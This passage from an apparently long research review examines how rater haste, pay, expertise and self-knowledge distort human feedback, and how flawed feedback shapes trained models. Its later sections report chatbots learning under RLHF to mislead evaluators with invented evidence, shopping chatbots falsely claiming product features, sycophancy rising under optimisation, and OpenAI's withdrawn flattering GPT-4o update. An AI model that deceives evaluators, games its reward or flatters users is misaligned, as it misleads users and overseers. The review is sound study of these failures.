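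This last finding is a problem for much of the research on time pressure, which uses written dilemmas. If slow, careful answers to trolley problems don't predict what people do, we may learn little about how haste affects decisions with real consequences by comparing those answers with fast ones.

Real choices don't always reveal what people value. FeldmanHall's participants may have meant what they said about sparing others and then given in to temptation. If asked afterwards which choice they stood by, some would surely have picked the imaginary one. People may also pay less than something is worth to them because they are short of cash. In the mouse experiment, the real choice is better evidence of what participants valued than the imaginary one, because they had nothing to gain by pressing the button and could see what was at stake.

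Raters' judgements are nearly always hypothetical. The woman comparing advice about a father with dementia does not have a father in danger of losing his car, and she will not have to deal with the results if the advice is bad. With nothing at stake, she is not tempted to favour her own interests, but she has to imagine how the advice would work out. Paying her more per hour would not change this. Feedback from people who had followed the advice might help, although they would have interests of their own.

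### How the evidence on the three conditions compares

Time pressure has the strongest evidence of a direct effect on value judgements. Researchers have randomly assigned thousands of people to deadlines. When dividing money, hurried participants leaned in a consistent direction, while other participants moved away from it when they could revise a quick answer. For moral verdicts, the average effect is close to zero, but particular dilemmas show larger shifts that no current theory predicts well.

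The best experiment on incentives is more rigorous than most of the work on deadlines, but it used problems with right answers. The evidence on value judgements shows that people choose differently when something is at stake, but not which choice they would endorse. None of these experiments tested pay that rewards speed, the most worrying incentive for raters.

The evidence on expertise is the weakest of the three. It comes from comparing people who already differ in many ways, and from tests that can detect unstable verdicts but not bad ones. It gives good grounds for doubting that philosophers are immune to framing, but we can learn much less from it about whether an ordinary person who learned what a specialist knows would reach a judgement she was happier to stand by.

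## Experiments with people rating AI answers

Comparing how specialists and other people judge the same AI answers can show what the specialists notice and the others miss. Wu and Aji (2023) ran an early test of this, mostly about facts, in *Style Over Substance*. They had GPT-4, an OpenAI model, write six kinds of answer to each of 40 general questions. Some answers were correct, some contained factual errors and some had spelling or grammar mistakes. Every kind came in a version of about 100 words and one of about 50. The answer with major errors to a question about dealing with stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", an invented mixture of flute-playing and yoga.

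Wu and Aji asked 377 crowd workers and 20 people they called experts to choose between pairs of answers. They used these choices to calculate Elo ratings, which come from chess. The gap between two Elo ratings gives an expected result, much as in the Bradley–Terry model. Based on the crowd workers' choices, long answers with several major errors were rated 1,025 and short correct answers 970, so crowd workers would favour the wrong answer about 58% of the time, counting ties as half. Based on the experts' choices, the ratings were 892 and 1,029, so experts would favour the wrong answer 31% of the time.

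Asking only about accuracy did not help the crowd workers. They rated short answers with major errors at 955 and short correct answers at 963, which implies that they would choose the correct one about half the time. The experts' ratings for the same answers imply a rate of about 81%.

Wu and Aji used "expert" loosely, to mean someone with a master's degree from an English-speaking country, and they picked questions that needed no special knowledge. The difference between the experts and the crowd workers therefore probably has more to do with care than with expertise, since anyone who stops to think will doubt advice about drinking ten cups of coffee a day. The experts took about two minutes per comparison, while the crowd workers could answer after 20 seconds.

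### Where lay and clinical raters part

Emotional support depends more on values. An AI comforting a woman who thinks her sister missed the wedding out of spite can either accept her explanation or suggest that there might be another. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) studied how well people notice this difference. They had GPT-5.6, a later OpenAI model, reply to about 3,000 Reddit posts in which people vented or asked for advice. It replied to each post three times, once with no special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a therapist.

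Chi and colleagues looked for three behaviours in the replies. "Soothing" means comforting the user, "reframing" means offering another way to see the situation, and "endorsing" mainly means agreeing with the user about what caused the problem or who was in the wrong. Two AI judges found that the friend and the therapist both soothed more than the version without instructions. But the friend endorsed more and reframed less, while the therapist did the opposite.

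Two raters with clinical training and 94 American adults then judged a smaller set of replies. In 86% of the cases where both clinical raters found soothing, a majority of the lay raters found it too. For endorsing, the figure was only 60% (18 of 30). The lay raters also rated the three versions about equally helpful, with averages of 2.73 for the plain version, 2.87 for the friend and 2.78 for the therapist, out of 4. So they were much less likely than the clinical raters to notice when a comforting reply had also taken the user's side, and their helpfulness scores did not reflect it.

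This doesn't show that the lay raters liked the wrong replies. The clinical raters recorded what each reply did, not whether it was good, and endorsing can be the right response when someone has treated the user badly. The clinical raters also agreed only modestly about endorsing, at 0.40 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.80 for soothing. The friend and therapist versions differed in endorsement by only about a third of a standard deviation, so similar helpfulness scores don't prove that raters are indifferent to endorsement.

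A developer who collects only helpfulness scores can't tell whether raters noticed the endorsement and approved, or missed it. The developer could help separate the two by telling these raters what the clinical raters found and asking them to score the replies again. The raters were also reading strangers' posts, and the people who wrote those posts may find it even harder to see that a reply has accepted their version of events.

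### Raters who explain a choice they did not make

Raters can reconsider a choice only if they know what they chose. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether they do, using the trick from earlier studies with photographs of faces. Fifty people recruited through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, each read 20 short exchanges with an AI assistant and picked the better of two answers. After ten of these choices, participants saw a new page with a single answer, presented as the one they had picked, and were asked why they had picked it. In four of the ten cases, it was the answer they had rejected. The page had no "A" or "B" label and did not show the other answer, so participants had to rely on memory.

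Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected, and 39 of the 50 people objected to none of their four. In one exchange about why Lucifer is called the morning star, a participant chose an answer that mentioned the planet Venus, which shines like a star in the morning. The next page swapped in the other answer, which said Lucifer is itself a planet, and the participant praised it for being "specific and accurate".

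Such clear reversals were a minority. Wu sorted the explanations according to which answer they fitted.

| What the participant wrote about a swapped answer | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An objection that this was not the answer they chose | 18 | 9% |
| Reasons that fitted the answer they had chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Reasons that fitted the swapped answer | 42 | 21% |
| Reasons too vague to match to either | 71 | 35.5% |

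In about a third of cases, people seem to have described what they remembered liking, even though the page showed them something else. Vague comments such as "Good response. I like it" could have come from these people or from those who had adopted the answer they originally rejected. On these figures, participants adopted the rejected answer in between 21% and 57% of the swaps.

Some participants who never objected had probably noticed the swap. Nine of them described it in a questionnaire at the end. Including the 11 who had objected at least once, 20 of the 50 participants showed some awareness of it. A participant who thinks the website has made a mistake may prefer to carry on and get paid. Wu also cites measurements of pupil size that suggest people can register a swap without reporting it.

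The experiment shows that raters seldom correct a mistake about their own choice, and that their written reasons can be poor evidence of why they chose as they did. Both are problems for developers who want to check ratings by asking raters to explain or confirm them. The experiment does not show that 91% of labels are wrong, because in ordinary rating nobody swaps the answers and the software records what the rater clicked. This also limits Wu's argument that it makes no difference to a developer if raters notice a swap but say nothing, because the wrong label stays in the data.

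Wu's participants agreed with the dataset's original labels only 56.1% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. This result is less striking but may matter more for ordinary ratings. Many of the pairs may have been nearly equal in quality, which would have left raters with little to remember and little reason to defend one answer over the other.

The sample was small and came from one website. Wu's margin of error, 86% to 94%, is probably too narrow, because it treats four swaps shown to the same person as independent. AI models also classified the explanations. Professional rating software often keeps both answers on screen, which should make a swap easier to spot.

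### What people think drives their preferences

People can also misjudge their reasons when nobody has interfered with their choices. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) asked 50 people who handle email at work when they would want an AI to draft a reply. The researchers wrote 16 scenarios covering every combination of four features: the email's urgency, the effort needed to answer it, the sender's importance and whether the request was routine. Each person saw 15 pairs of emails and picked the one in each pair they would rather have help with.

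Effort predicted these choices best, with a correlation of 0.60 between how much effort an email required and how strongly people wanted help with it. The correlation for urgency was about zero. Yet when participants ranked the four features afterwards, urgency came first on average. About 20% of the explanations they gave right after a choice mentioned urgency, compared with 66% of their comments at the end.

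Lai and colleagues overstate this result when they call it a complete inversion of people's preferences. On a ranking from 1 to 4, participants placed urgency and effort almost level, with averages of 2.06 and 2.18. An average effect of zero can also hide real effects that cancel out. People seemed to want help with urgent routine emails but not with urgent unfamiliar ones, although this pattern could be due to chance. If the pattern is real, they were right to say that urgency mattered.

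Relying on what people said they valued made predictions only slightly less accurate. A rule that weighted the four features by participants' own rankings predicted 57.7% of their choices, compared with 58.9% for equal weights and 61.3% for weights based on their behaviour. The last figure is inflated because the researchers derived those weights from the same choices. Wanting help with an email is also different from judging an answer. Still, a developer who asks raters what they care about, and writes the scoring instructions accordingly, may end up with worse weights than if they hadn't asked.

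### What raters read before they choose

Recording what raters read gives some information about their choices without relying on their explanations. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) blurred the text so that raters could read only the part under the mouse pointer. They paid 300 people $3 each for a tutorial and ten comparisons. Three people judged each of 1,000 pairs of AI answers.

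Raters often decided before they had finished reading. They skipped more words towards the end of an answer, and more in the answer they rejected (about 22 words on average) than in the one they chose (about 16). Skipping the rest is sensible when an answer is plainly bad from its first sentence, but risky when the important part comes last. For example, an answer about a father with dementia might open warmly and mention the driving assessment only in its final paragraph.

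In 54% of comparisons, raters returned to something they had already read. In 38% they went back to the answer they later chose, and in 25% to the one they later rejected. This looks more like confirming a decision than testing it, although raters may return to the answer they find more interesting.

Raters who agreed with each other re-read more often, while those who disagreed switched between the two answers more often and read more slowly, taking 338 milliseconds per word compared with 315. One explanation is that a second look at one answer helps a rater decide, while repeated switching is a sign that the rater can't. The difficulty of the pair could also explain all of these differences, since two answers of similar quality would cause both more switching and more disagreement.

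In this study, raters who agreed had read about the same share of the words (58%) as those who disagreed (57%), so the comparison gives no sign that skimming makes ratings less consistent. It can't show whether skimming makes ratings worse, because agreement is an imperfect measure of good judgement. Raters who all stop reading at the same point may agree because they have missed the same thing.

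### Comparisons, rubrics and length

To test whether raters choose well, researchers need answers whose relative quality they know in advance. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) created these for 30 legal tasks, such as summarising a contract's restrictions for a client. They had the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 write "excellent", "good" and "intermediate" versions by varying its instructions on qualities such as thoroughness, precision and nuance. Fifty-one lawyers, with a median of ten years' experience, judged the results. For some tasks they picked the better of two versions, and for others they scored each version against a rubric, a list of criteria worth set numbers of points.

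| | Comparisons | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Median time per judgement | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |
| How often the higher-quality version won | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Match with the intended ranking after pooling | 0.91 | 0.15 |

Guessing would score 50% in the second row, so the rubrics hardly helped individual lawyers to distinguish the versions. The third row shows how well the ranking matched the intended one once the researchers combined all the lawyers' judgements on each task, where 1 is a perfect match. Individual comparisons were wrong a third of the time, but together they produced nearly the right order, as averaging should if the lawyers' errors were mostly random.

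A less encouraging explanation is that the lawyers preferred longer documents. The higher-quality version was also the longer one in 99.3% of the pairs, so a lawyer who always chose the longer document would have had an almost perfect score. To test this, Yang and colleagues rewrote the weaker version in some pairs to make it longer than the excellent one. Twelve of the lawyers later made 300 comparisons with these new versions. They preferred the excellent version in 43.7% of them, down from 70.3% when they had made the same comparisons with the original versions.

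A simple model separates the effect of length from that of other qualities. Suppose being longer adds L percentage points to a version's share of wins, being shorter subtracts L, and the excellent version's other qualities add Q. Then 50 + Q + L = 70.3 and 50 + Q − L = 43.7, so L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0. If both versions were the same length, lawyers would prefer the excellent one about 57% of the time. This estimate is rough because there were only 12 lawyers, and Q could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 13.

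Some of the effect of length may reflect quality, because a longer memo has room for more useful analysis. But the lawyers shared a preference for long documents. Pooling their judgements does not remove a shared preference, so this one probably explains part of the near-perfect pooled ranking.

Lawyers with at least 20 years in practice chose the intended version least often, in 56% of comparisons, compared with 74% for those with four to seven years. The senior group had only seven people. They may have judged worse, or they may have had good reason to prefer a shorter memo, in which case the "excellent" label is a poor standard for judging their choices.

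The rubrics failed partly because two versions received the same number of points on any given criterion about three-quarters of the time. Breaking a judgement into parts has worked better elsewhere. In *LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023), people checked whether long summaries were faithful to their sources. When raters checked individual clauses instead of scoring a whole summary, the typical spread between their scores fell from 14.0 to 7.8 points on a 100-point scale.

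The two studies are compatible because they measured different things. Krishna and colleagues measured agreement about a mostly factual question, which divides into claims that a rater can check one at a time. The value of legal advice may depend on how its parts fit together, and people can apply a rubric consistently and still miss this. Checklists are therefore more promising for checking the facts in an AI answer than for judging the answer as a whole.

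### Why slow ratings say little about deadlines

Two studies compared faster and slower raters, but neither shows what a deadline would do, because the raters set their own pace and people slow down for many reasons. In JudgmentBench, the higher-quality version won 65% of comparisons in the faster half of the evaluations and 71% in the slower half. But de Langis and colleagues found that raters who disagreed read more slowly, which points the other way.

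Suppose a rater spends one minute on easy pairs and gets 90% of them right, and three minutes on hard pairs and gets 60% right. Someone reading her records could conclude that fast judgements are better. But if a deadline then forces her to judge the hard pairs in one minute, and this lowers her accuracy on them to 52%, nobody could have predicted the drop from her records.

Raters also differ greatly in speed. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), participants compared 60 pairs of short stories, and their median time per pair ranged from 108 to 418 seconds. The slowest person may have been more careful, a slower reader or more easily distracted. In *Assessing Large Language Models on Climate Information* (2023), raters took less time to give high scores than low ones. Good answers may just be quicker to judge, so the timings alone don't show that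 haste makes raters generous.

Randomly assigning time limits would solve this problem, but nobody appears to have published an experiment that does this with people comparing AI answers. Some studies give all their raters the same time limit, but without a comparison group they can't measure its effect.

The nearest experiment is about taking advice from an AI. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) had 316 people solve logic puzzles about prescribing medicine to sick aliens, some under time pressure and others not. Under pressure, people accepted more wrong advice when they saw the AI's recommendation before giving their own answer than they did with other forms of help. Without pressure, the researchers found no such difference.

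In an earlier experiment, Swaroop and colleagues switched the timers on and off for the same 159 people. Those who began without time pressure changed how they used the AI when the timer appeared, and their behaviour stayed much the same after it was removed. If raters react similarly, removing a deadline may not immediately undo the habits it created. But raters, unlike people solving these puzzles, judge the AI's answer itself, and on a question of values there may be no right answer to show whether they relied on the AI too much or too little.

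### Experiments with raters' pay

There is more evidence on pay, but it also comes mainly from tasks with right answers. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers randomly offered some of them a bonus for good performance, but it had no consistent effect. In the earlier studies they review, performance pay made crowd workers more engaged in some cases and had no effect in others, and higher fixed pay did not reliably improve the quality of labels.

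At least one experiment has paid a bonus for preference comparisons. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025), raters could earn an extra half of their base pay by choosing correctly on hidden test questions. This can reward attention on clear cases, but not careful thought about comparisons where reasonable people disagree.

In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, extra work had a clearer effect than the bonus. Participants who had to correct each AI error they flagged made less effort to find errors and accepted more wrong figures. Raters paid a fixed sum per item have an even stronger reason to avoid extra steps. If a rating form requires a written explanation only for criticism, some raters will probably stop criticising. Nobody seems to have tested the effect of per-item pay directly by randomly paying some raters of AI answers by the hour and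 others by the comparison.

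## What happens to models trained on flawed judgements

Experiments on raters show how people misjudge AI answers, but not how much their mistakes affect a model trained on their judgements. To measure that, researchers have to train a model on judgements they know to be flawed and see how it changes.

### How many wrong labels a reward model can absorb

Wu, whose participants defended answers they had rejected, also trained two reward models on data with deliberately reversed preferences. The data came from the AI company Anthropic and contained 160,800 comparisons of chatbot replies. Wu swapped the preferred and rejected replies in a random 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the pairs. One model had 86 million parameters (its adjustable numbers), and the other had 2 billion. Wu tested both on 8,552 other pairs with their original labels.

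One measure was the reward margin, the average gap between the scores of the preferred and the rejected reply. Wu estimated that the margin halved in the smaller model when 16.3% of the labels were wrong, and in the larger model when 32.6% were wrong. Accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the preferred reply scores higher, changed little. In the smaller model it fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%. Developers usually check accuracy, so they could easily miss that a tenth of their labels were wrong.

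The Bradley–Terry formula explains the difference. Suppose 90% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, which with β = 1 gives A a lead of 2.2 points. Swapping 20% of the labels at random cuts A's share of recorded wins to 74% (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1) and its lead to 1.05 points. Accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, and A still does. With unlimited data, random swaps would not reverse the order of two answers as long as they affected fewer than half of the labels.

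A halved margin is not necessarily a problem, because if every gap shrank in the same proportion, a developer could restore them by doubling all the scores. Changes in the order of answers matter more. The smaller model disagreed with the version trained on the original labels on 11% of test pairs when 10% of labels were wrong, and on 20% when 30% were wrong. Since accuracy barely changed, the new choices must have matched the original labels almost as often as the old ones did. Two models trained on identical data from different random starting points would also disagree on some pairs.

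The models trained on swapped labels also relied more on length. The correlation between a reply's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them swapped. With half the labels swapped, the labels contained no information, but longer replies still tended to score higher. So random mistakes by raters can leave a consistent bias in the reward, even if the raters had no such bias.

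The effect also depended on which labels were wrong. Wu reversed the labels on either the 30% of pairs with the largest margins or the 30% with the smallest. Reversing the large-margin pairs left the reward margin largely intact, while reversing the small-margin pairs nearly eliminated it. With the small-margin pairs reversed, the smaller model disagreed with the version trained without reversed labels on 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% when the large-margin pairs were reversed.

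Wu's explanation is that much of what a reward model learns comes from close pairs. Training changes the scores most when the formula gave the recorded choice a low probability. If the preferred answer already leads by three points, the formula gives that choice a 95% probability, so a correct label changes the scores much less than it would if the two answers were level. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the formula gives the wrong choice in such a clear pair only a 5% probability, so a wrong label should change the scores a lot in the wrong direction.

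The test was also harsher than ordinary confusion, because Wu reversed every close pair. A rater who can't tell two answers apart will pick the worse one about half the time, which removes the information from close pairs but doesn't reverse it. Reversing them all is closer to what would happen if raters shared a bias that decided their close calls, such as a preference for long answers.

All these percentages are in addition to mistakes already in the data. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the raters on only about 63% of comparisons, and Wu takes this to imply that 10–15% of the original labels were wrong. But if researchers and raters made independent errors at the same rate, each group would be wrong about 25% of the time (0.755² + 0.245² ≈ 0.63).

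Finally, Wu used the reward models to select from a chatbot's replies to 200 prompts. The chatbot wrote 64 replies to each prompt, each reward model picked the reply it scored highest, and Wu scored these picks with the unspoiled reward model. Selecting with a reward model trained on the original labels improved the score by 0.335 points, but the improvement shrank as more labels were wrong and vanished when half were wrong. The spoiled models' own scores kept rising as they chose from more replies, so a developer who watched only those scores would have seen steady progress.

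### Chatbots that convince people of wrong answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots to write replies, which is more complicated than selecting them. People judged the chatbots' answers before and after the training.

They used two tasks. In the reading task, the chatbot had to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice. The answer key came from three to five people who had worked without a time limit. In the programming task, the chatbot wrote a program to solve a given problem. The program counted as correct only if it passed all the tests supplied with the problem, an average of 34.

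The researchers hired 35 people through the freelancing site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to judge the reading answers. They could see the passage and had three minutes to judge each answer, though the average passage had about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and would take perhaps a quarter of an hour to read. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests.

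Apart from the deadlines, the conditions were good. The researchers had started with groups of 45 and 20 people and dropped those who were careless or inaccurate in a trial round. They paid $3 for a correct verdict on a reading answer and $1.50 for a wrong one. For programs, pay ranged from $1 for a fully confident wrong verdict to $9 for a fully confident correct one.

Wen and colleagues trained the chatbots, which were small at 7 billion parameters each, with three different rewards. For reading, one reward model learned from people's ratings of arguments about similar questions, taken from an earlier study that had told its raters to do their best without a time limit. Another learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two chatbots. For programming there were too few human ratings to learn from, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest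 tests. This rule imitated the evaluators in a pilot, who had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests. Its results had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' verdicts, compared with 0.49 for true correctness.

After training, evaluators approved more of the chatbot's answers, but the share of answers that were correct barely changed. The table shows how the evaluators' verdicts changed. The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted as correct, counting only questions that the chatbot got wrong both before and after training.

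| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

An error rate of 58.5% is worse than tossing a coin, though part of it reflects a scoring rule that counted "not sure" as a rejection. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the reward, made more errors after the chatbot's training, so the increase didn't come from a few gullible people. Evaluators didn't try less hard either. They used the full three minutes for reading answers both before and after the training, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained chatbot (558 seconds compared with 540).

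The chatbots' mistakes were harder to spot after training. Before training, an argument for a wrong answer often contradicted itself or cited something irrelevant. Afterwards, it usually kept to one line of argument and supported it with invented or selective evidence. For example, a trained chatbot defended a wrong answer about open-access journals with made-up economic statistics, and the evaluator cited those statistics as a reason to agree. Programs written after training were more tangled, so evaluators relied more on running tests, and faulty programs often passed all three to five tests an evaluator wrote. One of these programs passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests.

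The deadline alone cannot explain the rise in errors, because it was the same before and after training. It may have made people easier to fool, but Wen and colleagues had no group without a time limit. The largest rise in the evaluators' error rate also came from a reward model that had learned from untimed judgements. In another test, on 160 of the 250 questions in each task, the researchers rewarded the chatbots only for being correct. Correctness improved, and false positives rose much less than they had under the flawed rewards.

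### A reward model that never read the passage

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and found a likely reason why even careful, untimed judgements produced such a misleading chatbot. Both reward models for the reading task scored arguments without receiving the passage, so they could only reward arguments that sounded right, whether or not they were true.

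The chatbot also had little information, because the code cut each passage to about 480 tokens, roughly a tenth of the average length. When Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to compare the full and shortened passages, it judged that 86–88% of the shortened ones did not contain enough information to settle the question. In their reruns, the trained chatbot picked the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. It could learn to argue persuasively for whichever answer it gave, even though it could not learn which was correct.

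They then repaired the version that used general preferences by giving the whole passage to both the chatbot and the reward model, switching to a newer chatbot that could take in longer texts, and having it reason before answering. Training now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. To see which change mattered, they kept the newer chatbot and the reasoning but again withheld the passage from the reward model and shortened it for the chatbot. Accuracy stayed near 50%, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. Access to the full passage therefore accounts for most of the gain, while the newer chatbot or the reasoning was enough to stop the decline.

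The original study's first author told Chandna and colleagues that the reward model lacked the passage because the human judges in earlier work had not seen the full text either. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other help deciding whether an argument was correct, and that the original paper does not mention the restriction.

This criticism is strong for the reading task and weaker for programming. The code cut off the problem description in about a third of programming cases and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. But most descriptions were complete, and rewarding the chatbot for passing two easy tests created an incentive to write faulty programs that pass simple checks. Chandna and colleagues did not retrain the programming chatbot or repeat any of the tests with human evaluators.

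The original human results are still good evidence that people with three minutes accept many wrong answers from a chatbot trained to sound convincing. But they are poor evidence that ordinary RLHF produces such a chatbot, because a developer would normally let the chatbot read the text it is asked about. The repaired experiment gives some reassurance about hurried feedback, because training still made the chatbot more accurate even though the reward model also learned from general human preferences. According to Wen and colleagues, such data often comes from untrained users who spend about a minute on a judgement.

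In real rating, however, time pressure can have a similar effect to the missing passage. A rater with three minutes for a text that takes fifteen to read will also judge an argument largely by how it sounds. If most raters worked this way, a reward model trained on their choices could learn to reward persuasive arguments even with the full passage available. Nobody has yet tested this by training one chatbot on hurried judgements and another on unhurried judgements of the same answers.

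### Ratings given before the outcome is known

Even a patient rater can be wrong about advice that nobody has acted on yet. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *RLHS* with chatbots that help people shop, choose restaurants and pick courses. In a typical case, a customer needs a television with 8K resolution (a very sharp picture) and wants to pay as little as possible. The chatbot knows the features of the three televisions on offer, but the customer has to ask about them.

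The researchers scored each result with a measure they call true utility:

- A customer who buys nothing gets 0.
- A customer who buys something without the required feature gets −1.
- A customer who buys something with the feature gets the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price she paid.

If two televisions have 8K resolution and cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the cheaper one scores 1 and buying the dearer one scores 0.77.

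A customer who rates a chatbot straight after the conversation has to predict how her purchase will turn out, and her prediction depends partly on what the chatbot told her. The chatbot can therefore get a better rating by making her more optimistic. If she rates it after seeing how the purchase turned out, exaggerating no longer improves the rating. Liang and colleagues argue that even a simulated outcome is enough, as long as the simulation does not depend on what the chatbot said. The chatbot cannot make such a simulation more flattering, even if the simulation is inaccurate.

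They also calculated how much hindsight a rater needs when the consequences are spread over time. Suppose each step brings a reward between 0 and 1, and each step counts γ times as much as the one before it. If a rater follows the Bradley–Terry formula and has seen the first N steps after the conversation, the steps she has not seen can shift her comparison by at most

γ^(N+1) / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9, this limit is 9 points with no hindsight, 1.1 points after 20 steps and 0.05 points after 50. The result assumes that she weighs the outcomes correctly once she has seen them, so it covers errors in predicting outcomes but not errors in judging what matters.

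The chatbots were trained on the judgements of another AI model, Llama-3.1-70B, with no human judgements involved. Llama played the customer, decided what to buy, simulated the outcome and chose between pairs of conversations, producing 10,000 training comparisons for each of the three settings. Some chatbots learned from preferences given straight after the conversation, and others from preferences given once the simulated customer knew whether her purchase had the feature she needed.

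In the main shopping experiment, training on immediate feedback gave an average satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but an average true utility of −0.71. Since no customer can score below −1, at least 71% of the simulated customers must have bought something without the feature they needed. Training with hindsight lowered the rating to 0.41 and raised true utility to 0.18. The same pattern appeared with a second chatbot, other training methods and the other two settings. True utility was still positive, at 0.12, when a much smaller model simulated the outcomes.

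The chatbot trained on immediate feedback learned to say that products had features they lacked. The effect also seems to have spread beyond shopping. On a test of recognising made-up answers to questions, a chatbot scored 0.57 before this training, 0.50 after training on immediate feedback and 0.58 after training with hindsight.

To find out how real people would react, Liang and colleagues recruited 200 participants through Prolific. Each had a required feature to look for, questioned one of two trained chatbots about the products, and decided whether to buy. Participants rated the chatbot, and those who had bought something then learned whether it had the required feature. Everyone then rated the chatbot again, and buyers could keep or return the item.

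| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First satisfaction rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People were about equally happy with the two chatbots until they saw the outcome. This is unusually direct evidence that people would take back a favourable rating, because the same participants gave ratings before and after seeing it. But the training feedback came from an AI, so the evidence only covers what happens when people use the trained chatbots.

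Liang and colleagues checked the simulated customer against people in ten shopping scenarios, with 30 participants for each. It preferred the same chatbot as the majority in all ten, and its purchases and other actions matched people's 95% of the time. This is encouraging, but a simulation that agreed with the majority only 75% of the time would still have about a 6% chance of matching it in all ten scenarios. Comparing the AI with the majority also doesn't show how much individuals disagreed.

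The simulated customer had no deadline, so haste did not affect the training result. She rated the chatbot wrongly because it was her only source of information, and more time with it would not have helped. The experiment also fixed her goals in advance, so her mistake was about a fact. Hindsight would be less decisive for the daughter who wants advice about her father's driving. She might learn whether he had an accident, but not how much risk his independence was worth.

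Hindsight can also leave gaps that a chatbot learns to exploit. In one case, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and two dishwashers had them, at $950 and $770. The chatbot trained with hindsight told her that only the $950 one did. She bought it, and it had the racks. The simulated outcome covered only the item she bought, so it would not have shown that she had overpaid.

### Training and sycophancy

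Immediate feedback can also reward a chatbot for telling users they are right. According to a review by Shapira and colleagues, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues had earlier found that people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's beliefs, even after allowing for how truthful it was. Shapira and colleagues also note that sycophancy often increases after training on preferences. But most of that evidence is observational, so it is hard to tell whether the cause is the learned reward, the optimisation method or the combination.

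Their own experiments with users' wrong guesses support the reward as a cause, because selecting high-scoring answers increased agreement only on questions where agreement had scored higher. A chatbot also agreed with wrong guesses more often after full RLHF than before it. The reward models favoured agreement slightly more often when the user challenged an answer with "Are you sure?" than when the user began by suggesting a wrong one.

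Developers may not be able to predict the effect of strong training from a mild trial run. Shapira and colleagues prove that under strong optimisation, a few agreeing answers with very high scores can make a model agree more, even if agreeing answers score lower on average. Suppose a chatbot agrees with a false belief half the time and corrects it the other half. Every correction scores 1 point. Of every 100 agreeing answers, 99 score 0 and one, perhaps an especially warm and well-written reply, scores 5. When the optimisation strength, k, is 0.5, training reduces agreement from 50% to 40%, so it seems to be working. But agreement rises to 48% at k = 1 and 97% at k = 2.

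### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the updated model tried to please users by flattering them, but also by validating their doubts, fuelling their anger, urging them to act on impulse and reinforcing negative emotions. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, and OpenAI says it had not fully appreciated how many people were asking for deeply personal advice.

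The update had added a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI describes this signal as often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it also says that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers, and that this probably amplified the shift. The update also included fresher data and better use of memory from earlier conversations. OpenAI believes that, together, these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

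Users' approval also helped the update pass its tests. OpenAI had tried it on a small number of users and compared their clicks, preferences and usage with those for the existing model. The users seemed to like it, but the trial was not an independent check on the thumbs-up reward, because it relied partly on the same kind of quick approval. The automatic tests looked good too, but none of those required before a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their doubts against the favourable results and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

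Users who click thumbs-up are judging answers to their own questions, and Shapira and colleagues expect the bias towards agreement to be strongest in that situation. They also click before acting on the advice, like the customers who rated a shopping chatbot straight after talking to it. In its shorter first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

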